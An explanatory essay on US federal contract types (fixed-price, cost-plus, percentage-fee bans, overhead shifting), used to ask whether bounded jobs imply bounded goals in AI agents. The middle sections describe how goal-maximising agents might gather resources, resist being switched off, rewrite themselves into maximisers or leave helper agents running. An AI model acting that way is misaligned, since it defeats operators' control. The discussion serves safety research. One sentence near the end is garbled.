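# Whether payment terms reveal anything about a contractor's goal boundedness

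## Two ways to pay a contractor, and the question they raise

Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts are the two main ways to pay a contractor when nobody knows at the start what the work will cost. Under a *fixed-price contract*, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the contractor bears any overrun and keeps any saving. Under a *cost-plus contract*, the buyer repays the contractor's allowed costs and adds a fee, so the buyer bears any overrun. The choice of contract settles who bears an overrun, but it doesn't settle how much the contractor wants. These are easy to confuse, including when reasoning from human work to the goals of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

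### The two forms

The US federal government uses both forms and defines each in detail. In *Contract Types*, a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service, Manuel (2014) distinguished the two by who bears the risk that wages or materials will cost more than planned. A fixed-price contractor whose costs exceed the price generally cannot recover the difference and must finish at a loss or default. Under cost reimbursement (the official name for the wider family, which includes a few contracts with no fee), the government bears that risk and repays costs that are allowable, reasonable and properly attributable to the job.

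The distinction is slightly less sharp in real contracts. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs federal purchasing, allows the parties to agree that a fixed price will move with a published index of material costs. A cost-plus contract has a ceiling, and a contractor who exceeds it without the contracting officer's approval does so at its own risk. Incentive contracts use a formula to raise the contractor's profit when costs come in under a target and lower it when they come in over.

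The "plus" is either a fixed fee or a percentage fee. The parties agree on a fixed fee at the outset. It does not change with actual cost, though it may change if the buyer changes the work. A percentage fee is a share of what the contractor ends up spending.

### The same job under each form

Suppose both sides expect a job to cost 100. The buyer can pay a fixed price of 110, or pay the actual cost plus a fixed fee of 10. If the estimate is right, the buyer pays 110 and the contractor earns 10 either way, so the results differ only when the estimate is wrong.

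| Actual cost | Fixed price: buyer pays | Fixed price: contractor earns | Cost plus fixed fee: buyer pays | Cost plus fixed fee: contractor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 130 | 110 | −20 | 140 | 10 |

If the actual cost is *C*, a contractor paid a fixed price of 110 earns 110 − *C*, so each extra unit of cost reduces its profit by one unit. Under cost plus a fixed fee, the buyer pays *C* + 10 and the contractor earns 10 regardless of cost. Compared with the fixed price, the buyer would pay 10 less under cost-plus if the job cost 90, and 30 more if it cost 130.

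The bottom row is based on the assumptions that the fixed-price contractor finishes the job and absorbs the loss instead of defaulting, and that the cost-plus buyer accepts all 130 as allowable and raises the ceiling to cover it. If the buyer didn't approve the full amount, the cost-plus contractor would bear part of the overrun.

The contractor in the top row keeps 20 because the buyer paid 110 for work that cost 90. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards*, the contract-pricing chief at the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) and the head of its audit agency recently signed a memorandum stating that contractors may keep what they gain through efficiency once the parties have set a fair price. In their view, a high margin does not by itself point to waste, because the contractor also took the risk of the outcome in the bottom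 row.

### Why Congress bars the percentage fee

If the buyer replaces the fixed fee with ten per cent of actual cost, nothing changes at a cost of 100. At 90 the contractor earns 9 and the buyer pays 99; at 130 the contractor earns 13 and the buyer pays 143. Profit is 0.1 × *C*, so the contractor earns more the more it spends, and the buyer has already promised to cover the spending.

Even before the US Constitution, members of the Continental Congress were concerned that some contractors ran up their costs to collect larger fees, according to Manuel. Similar abuses turned up before and during the First World War. In July 1940, as the country prepared for the Second World War, Congress barred percentage-of-cost contracts from a large programme of War Department building and land purchases, but expressly allowed the fixed fee. The Senate's version would have barred cost-plus contracting altogether.

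The U.S. Supreme Court explained the ban in *Muschany v. United States* (1945), writing that the evil of these contracts is that the contractor's profit "increases in proportion to" its own costs. A contractor who already holds a binding promise of repayment has an incentive to pay liberally for anything it can pass on. The case concerned land that the War Department had bought through an agent on a five per cent commission, and the Court found that these purchases fell outside the ban. The government knew the exact price on which the commission was based when it accepted each offer, so nobody could increase the commission later by spending more. By the same logic, a bidder may calculate its price as cost plus ten per cent, provided the total is then final.

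So the objection is to a profit that grows with costs the contractor has yet to run up. GAO, the congressional audit office, applied a four-part test to that effect in its decision B-183705. An arrangement breaks the rule if:

- the parties set a percentage rate in advance;
- the rate applies to actual costs;
- the contractor's entitlement is uncertain when the parties sign;
- the entitlement rises along with the costs.

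A sliding scale set the fee in that case, and at some points the fee fell as costs rose. GAO found a breach anyway because, overall, the contractor could still increase its payment by spending more.

The ban on percentage fees is current law as of October 2026. Congress enacted it in the U.S. Code's *§ 3905. Cost contracts* for civilian agencies and *§ 3322. Cost contracts* for defence. The regulation that implements these statutes is being rewritten. The ban is in paragraph (c) of the codified text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.102 Policies*, and in 16.101(b) of the *FAR Overhaul*, which replaces "shall not" with "must not". The law firm Wiley (2026) reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that virtually all agencies have already adopted the overhauled text as a deviation from the codified one. Regulators proposed the overhauled text as a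 formal rule on 18 September 2026 and gave no date for a final version. The timing hardly matters for the ban, since both texts include it and neither could override the statutes.

Both texts also require main contracts to forbid percentage fees in subcontracts, except when the main contract has a firm fixed price, presumably because the main contractor would itself pay for the padding.

The same section of the U.S. Code that binds civilian agencies also limits fixed fees, generally to 10 per cent of the estimated cost, so the example's fee of 10 is exactly at the cap. For defence research the cap is 15 per cent. This kind of cap does not bring the old problem back, because it depends on an estimate that the agency head settles before the work starts.

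Cost-plus contracts with a fixed fee remain legal, but they are now less favored. In April 2026 the White House order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies. Contracting officers must now justify any other type in writing, and agency heads must approve the larger ones, with exceptions for emergencies, research and early development. The order's stated reason is that a fixed price encourages contractors to control costs and deliver quickly "to maximize profits".

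### What this has to do with AI agents

That last phrase describes a contractor who would rather have 20 than 10, and presumably 30 rather than 20. Nothing in it suggests a point at which the contractor would have enough. Yet a fixed price for a fixed piece of work looks like a limited arrangement, and AI safety researchers care about whether an agent's goals are limited.

They would like AI agents to have a *bounded goal*, meaning one that leaves no further reason to act once its holder has reached a stated result within a stated scope and time. Someone who wants one fence painted white by Friday, and nothing else, has a bounded goal, but someone who wants as much money as possible does not, because there is always more to get. An AI agent here is software that pursues an objective over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing orders.

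The case for bounded goals starts with what an unbounded goal would give an agent reason to do. If more is always better, almost any extra resource is worth having, whether money, computing power or access to other systems, and being switched off is a loss because it ends all further progress. This holds for any agent that is good at working out what helps its goal, even one without malice or fear of death. An agent that wanted only one thing and already has it can't use spare money to get anything else it wants, and it loses nothing if it is switched off, so it has less reason to gather resources or resist its operators.

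An agent that can finish its task has less reason to keep running and gather resources, but it still has some. It has to keep running until it reaches its result, and it may find extra resources useful along the way. If it cares about being certain of the result, it might also go on checking and guarding it long after a person would have stopped. Even so, people worried about losing control of AI systems would understandably prefer an agent that can finish to one that cannot.

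When a homeowner hires a roofer, the roofer builds the roof, takes the agreed sum and leaves, and nobody has to struggle to make the roofer stop. Most paid work looks roughly like this, with a defined end, so useful work appears to be compatible with limited aims. One could argue from this that developers can build AI agents with limited goals and that such agents will be good enough for most of what people want done. This argument is a reconstruction, since no author seems to have published it in quite this form. The closest published claim is Eric Drexler's, that AI could develop as a collection of services, each of which, in the words of a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

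The argument goes wrong when it moves from a limit on the job or the pay to a limit on what the worker wants. The roofer stopped because the roof was finished and the homeowner was paying for one roof. The roofer could have wanted one roof's worth of money and then a long rest, or as much money as possible, with another roof to start on Monday. Anyone watching would see the same thing in both cases.

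Looking at the payment terms instead does not obviously help, as the table shows. The fixed-price contractor receives at most 110, while the cost-plus contractor receives up to 140, so the fixed-price contractor looks like the one with limited aims if we judge by receipts. Judging by profit reverses this, because the cost-plus contractor earns 10 in every row while the fixed-price contractor earns more with every unit it saves. Since the verdict depends on which column we pick, there is fair reason to suspect that neither column measures aims at all.

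There are two questions to separate here:

- **What do payment terms show about a contractor's goals?** Suppose an observer learns that a firm took a job at a fixed price and not at cost plus a fee. How far, if at all, should that shift the observer's view of whether the firm wants a limited amount or as much as it can get?
- **What does the frequency of bounded deliverables show about AI agents?** A *bounded deliverable* is a result with a stated scope, a test of acceptance and an end date. Grant that most paid work produces one. Does it follow that developers can build AI agents with bounded goals, and that those agents would be good enough?

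The questions could have different answers. Payment terms might reveal nothing about what contractors want, yet the number of bounded jobs could still mean that there is plenty of useful work for an agent that wants nothing beyond the job in hand. If every human contractor turned out to have modest aims, we still wouldn't know whether anyone can produce the same modesty in an AI agent, since any aims it has come from training rather than a human life.

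## Limits on the job, on the pay and on the goal

The word "bounded" can describe a job, the pay for it, or the goal of whoever does it. Drexler (2018) said in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with his later report, that many AI agents would pursue "bounded tasks with bounded goals". Those systems may well have both, but a bounded task does not imply a bounded goal, and establishing each takes different evidence.

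### A test for each limit

- **Bounded deliverable:** ask at what point the buyer has to accept the work. If there is no such point, the job is open-ended.
- **Bounded payment:** pay from one contract that cannot exceed a stated amount. Ask for the most that the contract can pay.
- **Bounded goal:** ask what the holder would do with more time, money or power after the buyer has accepted the work. If the goal is bounded, the holder has no use for them in pursuing it.

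Under a roofing contract, the buyer must accept the roof when it passes inspection, and the contractor can be paid at most the agreed price. The contract doesn't show whether the contractor's goal is bounded, because that question concerns what happens after the contract ends.

The job and the pay can come apart. A novelist on royalties hands over one manuscript by an agreed date, and no clause caps what the sales may bring in. A night watchman on a one-year contract at a flat wage has bounded pay but never hands over a finished result. The pay and the goal come apart just as easily:

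| | Bounded goal | Open goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded payment** | A retired roofer who takes one fixed-price job to buy a boat, then goes sailing | An ambitious firm on a fixed price that puts its profit into winning two more jobs |
| **Open payment** | A fruit picker on uncapped piece rates (a sum per crate) who goes home once she has earned the week's rent | A salesperson on uncapped commission who wants to earn as much as possible |

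The ambitious firm and the fruit picker are both ordinary cases, and neither could exist if payment terms determined a contractor's goals. The table doesn't show how common each case is, so payment terms could still be weak evidence about goals if one case is far more common than the one in the neighbouring cell.

Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts both belong in the top row of the table, so choosing between them doesn't move a contractor to the other row. The price caps the pay in a fixed-price contract, and the cost ceiling caps it in a cost-plus contract unless the buyer raises the ceiling. Each cap applies to only one contract, so the ambitious firm can accept the cap and sign another contract.

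### Scope, duration and satiation

A goal can have one kind of limit and lack another. The fruit picker's goal looks bounded on Thursday afternoon but rather less so over a year, because her rent comes due again next week. *Scope* is how much of the world a goal concerns, and *duration* is how long the goal lasts. *Satiation* is the point beyond which having more of something no longer serves the goal.

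"Keep this fence white" is narrow in scope but never ends. "Earn as much as possible by Friday" ends on Friday, but no amount earned before then is enough. "Vaccinate every child on Earth by 2030" has a deadline and a point of completion, though its scope is the whole planet. "Paint this fence white by Friday" has a narrow scope, a deadline and a point of completion.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a "Task" as, roughly, a goal that an advanced AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. The limit on effort serves as the satiation condition, since it requires that beyond some finite amount of effort, trying harder achieves nothing better.

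In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) held that nearly every practical job has natural limits "in scope and duration" or can be given them. This shorter list leaves out satiation, and an example in the same chapter shows why that matters. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Drexler that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess can have the enormous subgoal of turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In an earlier account of the conversation, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) wrote that Minsky also observed that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

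A chess game takes place on one board and ends at checkmate or a draw, so the goal is bounded in scope and duration. But if the goal is to play the best possible chess, nothing short of perfect play is enough, and a machine that can't yet play perfectly can always use more computing power to look for a better move. Getting computing power is an *instrumental subgoal*, something an agent seeks because it helps with many different goals. Other standard examples are getting money and staying in operation.

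Drexler answered that instrumental subgoals come from goals of indefinite scope and duration. In a bounded task, pursuing longer-term advantages "would offer no net benefit" and would waste resources. His example was Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence someone applies to the task.

The translation example is convincing for a system that turns one string of text into another, but its reasoning is harder to apply to the chess machine. A time limit on each move would help, since a machine can't convert much of the universe in three minutes. But an action is only wasteful if someone wants to save the resources it uses. A developer who pays for electricity does, but a machine that optimises only the quality of its next move has no reason to save them unless the developer gives it one. Drexler did expect developers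 to do something like this, by using optimisation pressure to suppress wasteful and off-task actions. His argument therefore depends partly on limiting the resources the system uses, as well as its goal.

A limit of that sort is a case of *bounded means*, a limit on how much an agent will spend, take or disturb to reach its goal, whatever the goal is. The cost ceiling in a cost-plus contract is one example, and a rule against blocking the road is another. Bounded means and bounded goals are independent. A firm that wants every roofing job in the country may still keep to its budget on this one, and someone who wants only one white fence might knock down the neighbour's shed to reach the back of the fence.

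Some safety research tries to limit an AI's means directly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define "low impact" so that a powerful AI would not modify the world extensively even when pursuing a simple or dangerous goal. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a problem with this approach. An AI that has to paint one car pink with as few side effects as possible may find strange ways to push those side effects ever closer to zero, so that the limit on means becomes another goal it never fully satisfies.

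### Why a ceiling on utility is not enough

Theorists usually represent an agent's goal as a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, a *maximiser* picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. An obvious way to build in satiation is to cap the numbers. The result is usually called a "bounded utility function", which sounds like a bounded goal.

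The phrase has confused even people who work with these ideas. In one forum exchange, a commenter argued that neural networks have bounded utility functions because a deployed network's goals extend no further than the numbers it outputs. Another commenter, who had first taken "bounded" to mean that the function's output is never infinite, asked whether the word referred to its inputs. The first replied that he meant which parts of space and time the function depends on, not the range of its output. He identified this with Drexler's scope and duration, and conceded that "bounded utility function" was a poor name.

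A function can have a ceiling on utility without a limit on scope or duration, or the reverse. For example, if someone counts white fences anywhere, forever, and each new fence adds half as much utility as the one before, their utility has a ceiling but its scope and duration have no limit. Even a function with both kinds of bound can fall short of a bounded goal. Arbital illustrates this with the scene from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron.

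Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and nothing scores above 1. Yet the broomstick maximises expected utility, which here is

1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full),

so what it actually pursues is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1. The cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. Another bucket makes success very slightly more likely, and so does the one after that, and the workshop floods.

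In the pink car example, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing in the utility function offsets it. Arbital describes the extreme case, in which every plan has a slightly better alternative that needs one more unit of energy, so the agent has a reason to use up all the energy there is.

The goal has a ceiling, but the broomstick is never certain that it has reached the ceiling. It therefore still has uses for more time, money or power, such as more buckets, better cameras and a guard on the cauldron. The deadline helps, because adding water after 1 pm cannot change whether the cauldron was full in time. How much it helps depends on how much the broomstick can do before then.

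People disagree about whether real AI systems behave like this. Jemal Young set the broomstick scenario aside as unrealistic in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a question he posted to a forum in February 2026. He thought current models settle for a good enough result and don't seem to reason about reducing uncertainty. One respondent countered that models stop mainly because they handle long stretches of work poorly, and that a much more capable model with the same values would maximise. Neither offered measurements. Young's observation counts against the idea that every system with a task to finish will behave like the broomstick, but it is little evidence about systems that are much better at planning.

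### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Another repair is to leave the utility function alone and change the rule for choosing. A *satisficer* accepts any option that reaches a set level instead of seeking the best one. For the cauldron, it could accept any plan with expected utility of at least 0.95. The broomstick can then find a plan that is reasonably sure to work, carry it out and stop. Arbital tentatively counts this as a genuine Task, but warns that the rule also permits flooding the workshop, since that plan's expected utility is above 0.95 too.

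Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already identified a deeper difficulty in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer values paperclips, one unit of utility each, and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It has no urge to make more or to keep recounting the ones it has. Then Armstrong supposed that it can rewrite its own code:

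1. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one.
2. Expected utility with a maximiser in charge is therefore at least as high as with a satisficer in charge. In symbols, E(U | maximiser) ≥ E(U | satisficer).
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches 9, turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that maximiser should reach 9 too.
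4. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the target.

Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless there are very well-made rules against every version of this move.

The inequality shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser. It doesn't support the title's claim that a satisficer would want to, since remaining a satisficer might reach the target just as well. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where it doesn't. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which misses the target. A maximiser would hold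 out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

Armstrong added the case to his post. Another commenter noticed that it depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. But she would then already be acting as a maximiser in this game.

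Other commenters objected to where Armstrong had put the limit. His satisficer checks the average number of paperclips, so a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ counts as success, because the average is ten. If the limit applied instead to the number actually made, so that any number above nine was worth the same as nine, that chance would be worth almost nothing. Sally would then value 9 and 10 equally and expect 8.5 whichever way she played, so she would have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that an agent like this is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He and one of the objectors eventually agreed that they differed only over words.

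For bounded goals, though, it matters a good deal where the limit goes. If it is in the utility function, the agent may, like the broomstick, keep acting to make success more certain. With a limit in the decision rule, the agent may stop, but the limit doesn't prevent it from doing far more than it needs to or from handing the work to something that will.

Arbital's *Other-izing* describes satisficing as a decision rule that is "reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable". A satisficer can approve of remaining a satisficer, but it can equally approve of becoming a maximiser. The danger doesn't depend on it rewriting itself. One of Armstrong's commenters thought the more realistic danger was that a satisficer would build a helper to gather resources, get what it wanted, and leave the helper running. Similarly, a homeowner who wants only one roof can hire a firm that wants to do every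 roof in town.

### Designs meant to stay limited

A commenter on Armstrong's post mentioned that a sensible model of a satisficer would include a resource cost. This is probably how most people would explain why they stop working. Suppose each extra bucket subtracts 0.001 from the broomstick's utility. A bucket that raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009, so it is worth carrying. The next one would raise the chance from 0.999 to 0.9999, which adds only 0.0009, so the broomstick stops. It also has no reason to become a maximiser, provided the resource cost includes everything the maximiser would go on to use.

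That proviso is hard to meet. If the agent counts only its own effort, building a helper takes little effort however much the helper consumes. Arbital notes that a sufficiently clever and lazy person might likewise build an advanced AI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort. An agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks is also still maximising the difference between them, so it has a reason to exploit anything whose use its designers forgot to count as a drawback.

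Armstrong returned to the subject in 2017. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower limit *q* and an upper limit *r*. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must take one as its score. Always taking the higher number gives an average of 2/3, and picking blindly gives 1/2. An agent that has to keep its average very close to 1/2 can pick blindly, but it can't become a straightforward maximiser, because its average would exceed the upper limit.

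His companion post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, explains why the upper limit matters. An ordinary satisficer has only a minimum, and the maximiser's plan clears that minimum if any plan can. An upper limit can rule out the maximiser's plan.

The resulting behaviour can be very odd. In one of his examples, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, and the agent must choose between the other two while keeping its overall average between 4 and 6. Always taking the better action gives (5 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 8.3, which is too high. The only fixed rules that work are circular, such as taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. Such an agent may also prefer not to learn something if the news could push its expectations out of range and it has no chance to rewrite itself first.

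Armstrong called the design "not useful for anything directly". It counters the claim that every non-maximiser turns into a maximiser, but it doesn't show how to build a safe non-maximiser. With slightly different numbers, the agent would still have an incentive to rewrite itself, though not necessarily into a maximiser. The upper limit also doesn't rule out extreme plans. An agent could average 1/2 by tossing a coin between a heavily optimised plan that scores 1 and a useless one that scores 0.

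Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which Arbital also discusses, uses randomness in another way. Roughly, it aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1 per cent, relative to what would happen if it did nothing, and never narrows the range further. Becoming a maximiser would narrow the range a great deal, so a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, is not indifferent to becoming one. However, it may fall short where good results are very unlikely without determined effort.

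*Aspiration-based designs* turns the idea of aiming at a level into a working procedure. The developer gives the agent a target for some total, such as an average of four apples. The agent works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from its current position, and it can meet the target if the target lies between them. At each step it finds one action that would fall short on average and another that would overshoot, then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the target. If the shop sells apples in packs of three and six, buying the small pack with probability 2/3 and the large one with probability 1/3 gives an average of four. The agent then adjusts its target for the next step based on what has happened.

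A carelessly designed agent that aims for a given average has the same fault as Armstrong's coin toss. Asked to keep a room at an average of 20 degrees, it might choose at random between 0 and 40. But usually only one plan, or a handful, will maximise a quantity, while a great many will hit a given average, so designers can favour plans whose results vary little or that disturb little else. The aspiration removes the agent's reason to seek ever more, but a separate limit on means has to keep it from reaching its target in a harmful way.

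Researchers developing these designs assume that people will write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the part of the system that learns how the world works. The designs therefore don't cover an agent built as one large network that learns how to choose during training.

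## How the profit motive works under each contract form

How hard a contractor tries to keep costs down depends partly on how much of each saving it keeps. One formula covers all the contract forms described so far. If a job costs *C*, the buyer pays

*P* = *a* + *bC*,

where *a* is a sum the parties settle in advance and *b* is what the buyer pays for each unit of actual cost. Subtracting the cost gives the contractor's profit:

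*P* − *C* = *a* − (1 − *b*)*C*.

Each extra unit of cost therefore changes profit by −(1 − *b*), which is the slope of profit against cost. The table applies the formula to the earlier job, which both sides expect to cost 100. In the incentive contract, the two sides split any saving or overrun equally.

| Contract | *a* | *b* | Contractor's profit | Change in profit from saving one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
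| Fixed price | 110 | 0 | 110 − *C* | +1 |
| Incentive contract | 60 | 0.5 | 60 − 0.5*C* | +0.5 |
| Cost plus fixed fee | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost plus ten per cent | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1*C* | −0.1 |

All four contracts yield a profit of 10 if the job costs 100. The contractor gains by spending more only under the percentage fee, which Congress banned.

### What the slope changes

Suppose the contractor could save 10 on materials by spending a week haggling with suppliers. The week is worth 4 to the contractor, which can't charge it to the job. Haggling is profitable if (1 − *b*) × 10 is more than 4. The contractor makes a net gain of 6 under the fixed price and 1 under the incentive contract. It makes a net loss of 4 under cost plus a fixed fee and 5 under the percentage fee.

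A contractor would look thrifty under two of these contracts and slack under the other two, even though nothing about the contractor has changed. To infer the behaviour from the slope, we had to assume in every case that the contractor prefers more profit to less.

The preference can also be limited. The retired roofer works only to buy a boat. If the boat costs 15, a fixed price of 110 gives him reason to look for savings until the job's cost is down to 95. Up to that point, he behaves just like a firm that wants as much profit as it can get.

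In *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, a study for the US Department of Defense, Harmon and Arnold (2013) described the fixed fee as a source of *moral hazard*, meaning that the contractor has no incentive to do more than the minimum the contract requires. They modelled contractors as maximising their own value whatever mix of contracts they held. In such a model, any difference in behaviour between the contract forms comes from the terms, though real firms may not behave as the model assumes.

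### Why one job's slope can mislead

The slope describes one job, but a firm's profit comes from all its jobs, including those it hasn't won yet. How the firm acts on this job can affect the price of the next one.

Harmon and Arnold examined a weapon that the government buys in yearly lots, negotiating a fixed price for each lot with the contractor based on the latest known costs. Once the government learns that the contractor has found a saving, it pays less for later lots. The contractor also earns a smaller fee, because the negotiators calculate the fee as a percentage of expected cost.

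One hypothetical project costs the contractor $25 at the start and saves $14 a year. If the government sees the lower cost straight away, the contractor keeps one year's saving and then gives up $2.10 in fee on each later contract. The government repays the $25 plus a fee, but gradually over ten years. Allowing for that delay, the project is worth −$7 to the contractor, so the contractor turns it down. If the government finds out a year later, the contractor keeps the $14 saving for two years, and the project is worth $3, which makes it worth doing.

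Harmon and Arnold used invented numbers and didn't check the model against real contracts, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. The profit motive that normally leads a fixed-price contractor to look for savings can also lead it to turn one down.

The reverse can happen under cost-plus. A contractor might work hard on a job with a fixed fee, and even spend more than the government will repay, because a good result could lead to profitable work later. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, reported a common view that defence firms routinely lose money on cost-type research contracts early in a weapons programme in order to become the only producer. They then hope to earn large profits on fixed-price production contracts, when the government has nobody else to buy from. Someone who saw only the research contract might conclude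 that the firm had little interest in money.

### One firm with both kinds of contract

In October 2012 Christopher Kubasik, then president of the defence company Lockheed Martin, told stock analysts that "we're about 50% cost plus 50% fixed price". Harmon and Arnold quoted the exchange because it bore on how the company handled its overhead. The even split also makes it very hard to treat the form of a contract as a sign of the contractor's goal.

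If a single wish for profit lies behind both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts, nobody can tell from the form of one contract whether that wish is bounded or open. Lockheed did half its business under each form, at the same time and under the same management. If cost-plus were a sign of a bounded goal and fixed price a sign of an open one, Lockheed would have had both kinds of goal at once. The same would be true if the signs were reversed.

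The two contract forms often cover successive stages of the same work. A firm usually develops a military aircraft under a cost-type contract and then builds it under a series of fixed-price ones. A large company may not have a single goal, and its cost-plus divisions might be run by people with more modest aims, but it would be odd if the firm's aims changed each time it moved from one stage to the next.

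The reply also fails for a contractor who works alone. A roofer whose goals stay the same might quote a fixed price for a new garage roof one day and agree the next to repair a 200-year-old farmhouse at cost plus a fee, because nobody knows what is under the farmhouse's tiles.

This argument implies that the form of a single contract doesn't reveal the contractor's goal, though contractors with modest aims might still choose one form more often than ambitious ones do.

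### Moving overhead from one contract to the other

A firm that holds both kinds of contract can sometimes profit from the combination. *Overhead* means costs that belong to no single job, such as head-office rent or the accounts department. The firm has to divide these costs among its jobs, and defence contractors have usually done so in proportion to direct labour, the wages they charge to each job.

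Suppose a firm has overhead of 20 and two jobs, one at a fixed price and one at cost plus a fixed fee. Each job uses labour worth 50, so each is allocated 10 of the overhead. The cost-plus buyer reimburses its 10, and the firm has to cover the other 10 out of the fixed price, which the parties have already agreed.

Now suppose the firm buys more ready-made parts for the fixed-price job, cutting its labour to 30 and spending the other 20 on parts. On the cost-plus job it does the opposite, making parts itself that it would otherwise have bought, so labour there rises to 70. Each job has the same direct cost as before and total overhead is still 20, but the labour split has moved from 50:50 to 30:70:

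| Labour split (fixed price : cost-plus) | Overhead the firm covers from the fixed price | Overhead the cost-plus buyer repays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 : 70 | 6 | 14 |

The firm gains 4, and the cost-plus buyer pays 4 more for the same work. The firm would still gain if the new arrangement wasted 3 on the fixed-price job.

Rogerson, who wrote his study for the research organisation RAND, analysed this incentive in general. He considered how far each product's price responds to its recorded cost, which corresponds to *b* in the payment formula. If a firm spends one more unit on labour for a job and one less on materials, its profit changes by

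*R* × (*b* − *A*),

where *R* is the overhead per unit of labour and *A* is the average *b* across the firm's jobs, weighted by labour. In the example, *R* is 20/100, or 0.2. At the starting split *A* is 0.5, so adding a unit of labour to the cost-plus job gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, and taking one off the fixed-price job gains another 0.1. Each unit that the firm moves in this way is worth 0.2 in total, and 20 units are worth 4.

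Rogerson's example shows that a firm can profit from outright waste. A firm makes one defence product and one commercial product, with $100 of labour on each and $300 of overhead allocated in proportion to labour. The market fixes the commercial price, and the defence price equals recorded cost, which starts at $250. If the firm burns $100 and records it as labour on the defence product, that product's share of the labour rises to two-thirds, and its share of the overhead rises to $200. Its recorded cost is then $400, so the firm receives $150 more after wasting $100.

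This has the same effect as a percentage fee, although nobody has agreed to one. It is also hard for auditors to catch because the firm did spend the money and, as Rogerson pointed out, auditors can check fairly well whether a firm spent what it said it would but are fairly poor at judging whether it needed to. He expected firms to prefer changing the mix of labour, parts and machinery to simple waste, since they would at least get some use out of the extra labour.

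Rogerson estimated from the overhead rates of four large aerospace contractors that an extra dollar of labour would bring in between $1.20 and $1.44 of revenue on a well-funded contract with only one possible supplier. This estimate shows how much a firm could gain, but not how often firms took the opportunity.

Rogerson also warned that the type of contract is a poor guide to *b*. When the government negotiates a fixed price with a sole supplier, the price follows the expected cost almost dollar for duration of the negotiation and becomes fixed only when the parties sign. Under a cost-plus contract, *b* can drop to zero once spending reaches the ceiling, and firms sometimes accept ceilings that they expect to exceed. Rogerson thought that competition mattered more than the form of the contract. The form is therefore an unreliable sign of the contractor's incentives, and a weaker one of its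 goals.

### Whether firms actually shifted their overhead

In *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry*, McGowan and Vendrzyk (2002) confirmed that US defence contractors made abnormally high profits on government work from 1984 to 1989, when there was relatively little competition for defence contracts. They found no evidence that cost shifting was the reason. They also found no sign that the 100 largest contractors, which probably had the most market power, used cost shifting to exploit the lack of competition. They concluded that the high profits more likely had causes other than accounting.

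The incentive still exists despite this result, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever a firm allocates overhead according to labour and one buyer repays more of its costs than another. The dispute is about how much difference it made. Perhaps firms found it too much trouble to rearrange production for the sake of the accounts, or did so on too small a scale to explain the profits. McGowan and Vendrzyk were looking for the source of high profits, not testing whether firms used too much labour on some contracts.

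Cost-plus work also gives a firm a reason not to cut overhead. If a cost-plus buyer repays half of a firm's overhead, a cut of 10 gains the firm only 5. In simulations by Harmon and Arnold where the government saw the savings at once, a set of overhead cuts lost money for a firm with three-quarters of its work under cost-plus, roughly broke even for one with an equal split, and made money for one with three-quarters at a fixed price. When the government saw the savings a year later, the cuts made money under all three mixes.

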